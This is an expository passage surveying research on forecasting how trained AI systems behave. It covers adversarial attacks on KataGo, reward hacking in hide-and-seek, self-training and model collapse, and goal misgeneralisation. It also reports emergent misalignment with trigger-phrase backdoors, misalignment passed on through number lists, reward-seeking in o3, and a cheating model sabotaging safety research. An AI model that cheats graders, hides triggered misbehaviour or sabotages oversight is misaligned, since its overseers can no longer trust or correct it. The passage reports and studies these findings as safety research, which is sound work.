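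The forecast of a game's result contains information that the forecasts of its moves leave out. In Arbital's example, you give a probability to each possible move by IBM's chess program Deep Blue, and a second player picks moves at random with those same probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. This is because Deep Blue's unexpected moves are probably better than you realised, while the random player's are probably blunders.

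Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to agents that build their own successors. Such an agent must approve a design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. It would need to know about the successor's goal and competence, which is the kind of knowledge the airport passenger has.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) produced a player that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had also learned by self-play. The reasoning above would have predicted a win for KataGo, because it is much stronger than any human.

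Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early and weak ones, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network, instead of its own, to predict KataGo's replies. It could not read KataGo's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass like any other player.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from making such passes and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

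The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Amateurs could beat the adversary easily. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

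KataGo was vulnerable because it had practised against copies of itself, which seldom or never set up such rings. Its strength was an average over the positions that arise between such players. An idealised form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not. Yudkowsky's passenger assumes that the driver knows the city, and the equivalent assumption about KataGo failed in the positions the adversary created.

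KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, it won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old method. Another adversary found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot legally capture the stone that took them.

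The next defence alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. After a little training, each repaired version beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. Yet a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the final version when that version searched 512 positions per move. The attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final version. It was less effective when the defended program searched more deeply, so the defence had some effect.

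The last defence replaced the kind of network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, which processes images differently, but the new program was vulnerable too. The network design had been a plausible cause because, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against at least five other leading Go programs, all built on KataGo's kind of network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against an equal that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

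### Hide-and-seek and reward hacking

Self-play can also surprise the people who built the environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team earned points for using the boxes or ramps.

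At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected development to stop here. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent move while standing on a box and holding it, and the box moved with the agent. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built. OpenAI admitted that its researchers "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

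The sequence was unforeseen, but it was fairly stable across training runs as long as the rooms varied enough. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers reduced the variation. A forecaster who had watched one run could therefore have predicted quite a lot about the next.

Surfing on boxes is an odd way to find the hiders, but other strategies defeat the point of the game. Packt Hub reports that, without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to run away with a box forever. This is reward hacking, the danger Samuel had guarded against by fixing the piece-advantage term in his checkers program. The researchers wanted the agents to hide, but the score measured only whether a seeker could see them. Baker and colleagues penalised agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

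Reward hacking limits what one can predict from a known goal. Someone who knows the score can expect the trained agents to score well. The forecast that they will also do what the designers had in mind needs the further assumption that no easier way of scoring exists, and box surfing shows how hard that is to check even in a small simulated room. (Whether such training also makes a system seek reward in general is a question about its behaviour in new situations.)

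### Learned learning rules

In all these systems, people wrote the rule that updates the weights from experience. A computer can also learn this rule by running one training loop inside another. The inner loop trains a model with the current rule, then the outer loop measures how well the model did and adjusts the rule.

The one-parameter model from the start of this report shows the principle. It starts at w = 1 with input 2 and correct answer 6, and after one step with learning rate η its loss is (4 − 32η)². At η = 0.05 the loss is 5.76 and its slope with respect to η is about −154, so the outer loop should raise the learning rate. Further outer steps lead to η = 0.125, which brings w to 3 and the loss to zero in one inner step. However, this learned rate works only for similar problems. If the input is 4 instead of 2, each step with η = 0.125 triples the distance from the right answer,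 and training diverges.

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the idea in 2016 by replacing a hand-written update rule with a small neural network. It was faster than standard methods at training networks similar to those it had been trained on. The learned rule stopped working well when the researchers changed the nonlinear step in those networks to the one that replaces negative sums with zero. In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google trained a much larger learned optimiser, VeLO, on a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 chip-months of computation. VeLO needed no tuning and often beat carefully tuned standard methods, but it did worse when models were much larger or training runs much longer than those it had been trained on.

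Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a machine had discovered a reinforcement learning rule better than those people had designed. Their agents made predictions whose meaning nobody had fixed in advance. A separate network set the targets for the agents' actions and predictions, and an outer loop adjusted this network so that the agents earned more reward over their lifetimes. The rule discovered on 57 Atari video games outperformed existing rules both on those games and on a set of games that had not been used to discover it. A rule discovered on 103 environments performed even better on unfamiliar tasks.

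Once the outer loop stops, such a rule is fixed and anyone can run it, but its inventors have to study it by experiment, much as they would a trained network. Oh and colleagues found, for instance, that the agents' unexplained predictions tended to spike shortly before large rewards. Forecasters can't assume that theorems about gradient descent apply to such a rule.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

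A program can check who won a board game, but most text has no such test, so self-training of language models began with questions whose answers people already knew. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning for each question and gives an answer. If the answer is right, the program keeps the reasoning. If it is wrong, the program gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The program then fine-tunes the original model on all the reasoning it kept and repeats the process with the improved model.

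STaR raised a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge from 36.6% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model about thirty times as large. STaR's weakness is that it checks only the final answer. The test has five options per question, so bad reasoning reaches the right answer by luck a fifth of the time, and STaR then uses that reasoning as training material.

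In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the base model wrote a group of answers. Simple programs checked whether each one was correct and in the required format. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

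If 4 of 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one of about −0.58. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. The answers grew much longer during training, as the model began to check and revise its work. They were also hard to read and often mixed languages, since the reward did not penalise either.

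DeepSeek's model still needed people to collect the questions. Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement in *Absolute Zero*, published in May 2025. One model both sets the problems and solves them. A problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code to confirm that the problem is valid and, later, to check the answer. The model earns a reward for solving a problem, and it also earns one for setting it:

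reward for setting a problem = 1 − (share of attempts that solve it), or 0 if no attempt succeeds

The model gets no reward for posing a problem that every attempt solves or that none does, so the best problems are those it can solve only occasionally. This makes the difficulty rise with the model's skill, as happens automatically in Go self-play. Starting from one trivial program, a model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on several mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. It had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code in pretraining, so "zero" refers only to the later stage of training.

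### Why the check should come from outside the model

These loops depend on answers being easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that finds the factors only occasionally can therefore generate many attempts, and a simple program can pick out the correct ones for training.

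How much the model gains depends on how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. A perfect checker keeps only the right answers, so the training data are 100% right. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones gives data that are 67% right. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gives data that are 40% right, the same as with no checker.

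A model that judges its own answers may miss its mistakes, because the gap in its knowledge that produced a mistake may also hide it. Some methods instead collect many answers from the model and treat the most common one as correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of consensus as one way to obtain a training signal while a system is in use. It works if the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered. If the model is right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, training on the consensus will make that mistake more frequent.

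Repeated training can also reinforce wrong answers that the checker accepts. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because it had found that such judges are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. Exact checks are harder to exploit, but they exist mainly for mathematics, code and games, and a program can still pass software tests by looking up the expected outputs. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about a self-trained model's progress on checkable tasks than about its ability to write a good essay.

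### New abilities or old ones

AlphaGo Zero acquired abilities it did not have at the start. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives language models new abilities or mostly brings out those they acquired in pretraining. If it only brings out existing abilities, one could predict what it will achieve by studying the base model.

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each of them many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

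pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and that training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they tested makes models more likely to find solutions the base model could already find, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. They also inspected the reasoning on hard problems to check that the base models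 were not just guessing.

Rulin Shao and colleagues found further support for this view in 2025. They trained one widely used mathematics model with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points. Correct rewards raised it by about 29 points. Most of the gain from random rewards must have come from habits the model already had, such as working through problems in computer code, which became more common. The effect largely disappeared with models from other families, so results for one model may not carry over to another.

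Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported contrary evidence in May 2025 from a training method they called ProRL. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded every time on some tasks that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where it had been strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

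These results fit together if training reinforces whatever already works and builds new abilities only slowly. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts contains a success, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem directly. Practice on easier, related problems may raise the success rate until the model can learn from the harder one. Self-play provides this gradual increase in difficulty in Go, and ProRL's long and varied training may have provided some of it. Short training runs on familiar mathematics mostly change how often a model uses the methods it already has, which also fits the small and fairly regular changes that such training makes to the weights.

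Work from 2026 lets models choose more of their own practice. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the company Induction Labs let a model explore a computer's command line, and it reached up to five times as many different situations as a model following a fixed strategy. The company then used only this experience to train a model that predicts how the command line will respond, and this model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of that skill. The computer's responses are the correct answers, so no person has to mark the predictions. The result shows that self-collected experience can be very good training material. It doesn't settle the dispute between Yue's and Liu's groups, because the company compared its model with another company's model rather than with many attempts by the model it started from.

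### Model collapse

When models are trained on the output of earlier models without any outside check, information can be lost at every round. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

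The simplest case is a bell curve fitted to its own samples. Start with a normal distribution of variance σ², draw n numbers from it, and calculate their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Then use these two values for a new normal distribution, draw n new numbers from that, and repeat. The calculated mean lies slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the expected variance shrinks a little at every round:

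E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. Rare cases disappear first. Values more than two original standard deviations from the centre make up about 1 in 22 cases at the start, but about 1 in 1,000 in a distribution with the same centre and 37% of the variance. The centre also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, in an unpredictable direction.

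A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run would still fall to about 36% of its starting value. A few runs with growing variance would keep the average up. The loss comes from sampling, since whatever a sample happens to leave out is unavailable to every later generation.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the experiment discards the original data, which developers have no reason to do. If each generation trains on the original data and everything generated since, the damage stays limited. They proved this for linear regression. When new data replace the old, the test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but when data accumulate, it never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first round. Experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules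 gave similar results. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept a random tenth of the original text in each round.

The same change keeps the bell curve from narrowing much. If round t fits the curve to all 100t numbers collected so far, it removes on average only a fraction 1/(100t²) of the variance. After 100 rounds, about 98% of the original variance is left. The original numbers are by then only 1% of the collection, but they were a large share of it in the early rounds, and the later samples come from distributions still close to the original.

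## 2019–2026: behaviour outside the training data

Keeping the original data stops repeated training from pulling a model away from the cases those data cover. But people also use models on cases unlike anything in the data, where even a model that never changes is hard to predict. Since 2019, researchers have found many models whose behaviour in such cases could not be predicted from their ordinary test scores.

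### Equal scores, different behaviour

In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained network and the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer, both set at random. On the usual test set, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training data contained very few pairs with the same words but different meanings, so a version that treated shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other lost almost no accuracy on the usual test.

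Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, named this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger set of ordinary test photographs would not have helped anyone choose among the classifiers, because it would only have measured their nearly identical accuracy more precisely. They found similar differences in medical models.

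### What the training data leave open

A model with two inputs shows how models that fit the same training data can behave differently outside it. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the two inputs are equal and the right answer is their common value, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.6) ends at (0.1, 0.9). The two trained models agree whenever the inputs are equal, but given the inputs 1 and −1, the first outputs 0.8 and the second −0.8. The learner's inductive bias and the arbitrary starting weights determine the behaviour that the training data leave open.

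In reinforcement learning, the training data also may not determine which goal an agent pursues. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

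Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level. Someone who knows only the training score can't tell which goal the agent has learned, and so can't predict its behaviour the way Yudkowsky's airport passenger predicted the destination, by knowing what the driver wanted. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but designers have to notice that the two goals coincide before they can make this change.

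Some researchers look for patterns in which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influence what the agents do there.

In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) use an economic model to study the same problem. The model describes an agent, such as an employee, a child or an AI system, whose preferences differ from its trainer's. The trainer prescribes actions in some situations, and the agent's bias shifts partway toward what it now does there. Suppose that the trainer wants the action 0 everywhere, the agent has a single bias of 1, and training covers half of all situations. Suppose also that training moves this bias halfway to the trained action. Training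 the agent to choose 0 then leaves a bias of 0.5 in the other situations. Training it to choose −0.2 introduces a small error in the trained situations but lowers the bias elsewhere to 0.4, and the average squared error falls from 0.125 to 0.10. Gao and Wolitzky call this over-correction.

The result depends on the agent having only one bias. If it can have a different bias for every situation, it can comply in the situations it was trained on and keep its old bias in all others. This resembles Wolpert's argument about learners without an inductive bias. Whether training carries over to new situations, and in which direction, depends on which kinds of change the learner makes easily.

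### Emergent misalignment

Training a large language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones in ways nobody intended. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance because they praised violence or proposed that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the fine-tuned model advised a bored user to try expired medications and chose Hitler as its favourite historical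 figure. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code had almost no effect if the user gave an innocent reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and what they implied about the assistant's intentions also mattered. In another experiment, the training answers contained flaws only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers often when the trigger was present and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

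Edward Turner and colleagues wrote later in 2025 that a survey of experts before publication had shown the result to be highly unexpected. In hindsight, inductive bias is a plausible explanation. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and a general shift toward a malicious character accounts for all 6,000 examples at once, while learning to write flawed code but otherwise remain helpful may require a more specific change. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation in the network's internal values. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened a feature associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, and artificially strengthening that feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

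The effect also occurs without malice. Astral Codex Ten describes a later experiment in which researchers trained a model to give the nineteenth-century names of birds. The model then behaved like a person of that century in other ways too, asserting, for example, that a woman's proper place is in the home.

Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in late 2025 that, in one test, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning tried to sabotage safety research in about 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread, though the model kept cheating. This matches the security-class control, where the same behaviour had a different meaning because of its context. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also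 reports the effect in open models, including one with 7 billion parameters.

But cheating does not always spread this widely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it was no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things only when the researchers added a prompt saying that its work would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Nobody has a general rule for predicting whether trained misbehaviour will stay with graded work, as it did here, or spread to casual conversation, as it did in the experiment described above.

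### Traits passed on through numbers

A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with the training data in the insecure-code experiment, but not with the data that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers called this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

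They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for control students.

The transfer generally failed when the student came from a different base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent toward some trait. If the student then takes a small step toward the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't move the student away from the trait and will usually move it closer.

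Suppose a model's output on number lists is w₁ + w₂ and the strength of its preference for owls is w₁. Fine-tuning the teacher raises w₁ by 0.1, which also raises its output on number lists by 0.1. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to match that output, gradient descent raises each of its weights by 0.05, so its preference for owls increases by half as much as the teacher's did. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect number lists may not affect its preference for owls, or may have the opposite effect on it.

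The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to copy a digit classifier's responses to images of noise. The responses came from extra output units that did not represent digits, yet the small network recognised more than half of real handwritten digits.

Systems that train on their own output usually meet the condition of a shared starting model. If a developer has a model write practice problems and then fine-tunes a copy of that model on them, the copy may acquire traits that no one can find by reading the problems. It is hard to say how much this matters in ordinary development, because the theorem covers only small steps and the experiments used a single teacher with a strong, deliberately added trait.

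### Reward-seeking

A language model trained by reinforcement learning could learn a particularly general unintended goal, to please whatever program or model is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards influence its behaviour. This is more specific than scoring well, which a model can do without any notion of a grader. It also differs from reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model will behave perfectly as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. In that case nobody can distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

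To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents to change what they believed. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. The more the copies' behaviour differs in line with their graders' preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is.

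They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that used reinforcement learning to teach it skills and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
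|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This difference is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent whichever side they put it on. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. There, too, the model followed the grader over users and developers more often at later stages, while its choices between other authorities changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, deliberate training in reward hacking raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

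*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the LessWrong user vigji (December 2026), describes an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the finding for o3, which was more capable and had much more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with the amount of such training and with a model's awareness of its own situation. But the negative result means that one can't assume every model trained on automatically graded tasks becomes a reward-seeker, and so far the clearest evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

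The usual repair for goal misgeneralisation, adding more varied training cases, does not work well against reward-seeking. Moving the coin during training separates two goals that had coincided, and the agent then earns less for pursuing the wrong one. A competent reward-seeker adapts to any such change, because it works out what each new grader rewards and does it. Højmark and colleagues conclude that more varied training cases are not enough to remove reward-seeking.

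### Trait Selection Decomposition

*Physics of RL* proposes that varied training may even make reward-seeking more common, and supports this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for testing such arguments by measurement. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, where a trait can be any property of a model's responses, such as mentioning the grader. The researchers verified the framework in several reinforcement learning set-ups.

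*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly a response shows the trait, and let w be the factor by which an update changes the probability of that response. The average of the trait then changes by

Δ(average of s) = Cov(w, s) + average of (w × Δs)

The first term is selection, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely. The second is transmission, the change in the trait within a given response. Transmission is zero for a trait one can read off the text, because the same text always has the same score, but it can be nonzero for a trait defined by a network's internal values.

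Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones mention the grader, or 20% overall. Training then raises the share of correct answers to 90%, so w is 1.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The share that mention the grader rises to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. The selection term accounts for the whole increase of 8 percentage points. Mentioning the grader need not have helped with any answer. It spread by "hitchhiking", meaning that it was more common among answers that earned a reward for other reasons and spread with them.

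The researchers tested the Price equation by training a model for 20 steps on school mathematics problems while tracking features of its internal values. They kept each feature fixed for any given text, which removed the transmission term. The equation accurately accounted for changes in the features' averages. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and timing of the change varied between features. The equation is exact for any update once everything in it has been measured, so the practical question is how far one can predict the end of training from measurements at the start.

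The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts such forecasts. Suppose that a fraction π of a model's attempts show some behaviour, and that their average advantage exceeds that of the other attempts by g. Let L be the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)). In the report's approximation, L changes at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant of the training procedure. Attempts with the behaviour push it up and attempts without it also help, because their advantage is below average. The factor π(1 − π) means that training can hardly act on behaviour that almost never occurs. If 2κηg is 0.1 per batch, a behaviour that starts at 10% takes about 130 batches to reach 50%, and one that starts at 1% takes about 1,080. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

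According to the report, a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically. Combining the initial frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the reward gave better forecasts than the initial frequency alone. The report also found that, across 318 training runs, changes to the reward accurately predicted how far training suppressed misbehaviour. Redwood Research makes the same division in its behavioral selection model, between how strongly training selects a pattern of reasoning and how likely the pattern was to begin with.

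The formula also gives a rough idea of why variety should favour reward-seeking. Suppose each training environment has its own trick for getting a high score, which a model uses at first in 10% of attempts there. Thinking about the grader works equally well in every environment, but at first occurs in only 1% of attempts. It gains from every batch, so it reaches 50% after about 1,080 batches however many environments there are. Each trick gains only from batches in its own environment. If batches are split equally, the tricks reach 50% after about 660 batches in total with five environments, and about 2,660 with twenty. Thinking about the grader therefore reaches 50% first when there are more than about eight environments, or more than about 76 if it starts at 0.1%.

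This calculation leaves out a good deal, including competition between strategies within an environment. But the toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar relation. Enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. It is uncertain whether this holds for large models, since environments may share tricks, and developers may notice grader-directed reasoning and train against it.

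### Alignment training that carries over

Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in other settings, so a small amount of good training might also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure. In one, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots made brighter within 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for just as long on the ordinary mixture alone.

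The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

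A control showed that the reward mattered more than the subject matter. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness significantly improved scores on none of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward improved seven. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, which lowered its score on a set of general alignment questions by 0.07. The same fine-tuning lowered the score of a model from before reinforcement learning by 0.46. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits protected the model, because any long reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change.

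Anthropic had reported a related result in May 2026 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test's also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. Two models could therefore get the same test score for different reasons and behave differently elsewhere, as the 100 versions of BERT did.

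In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The OpenAI results are compatible with this, since training can improve the average over 53 evaluations while making no difference in many situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly related. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between two evaluations was about 0.11 (1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated). This is more than chance would produce, so the evaluations do seem to share a common factor, but a model's rank on one gives very little information about its rank on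 another.

### Forecasting from the training data

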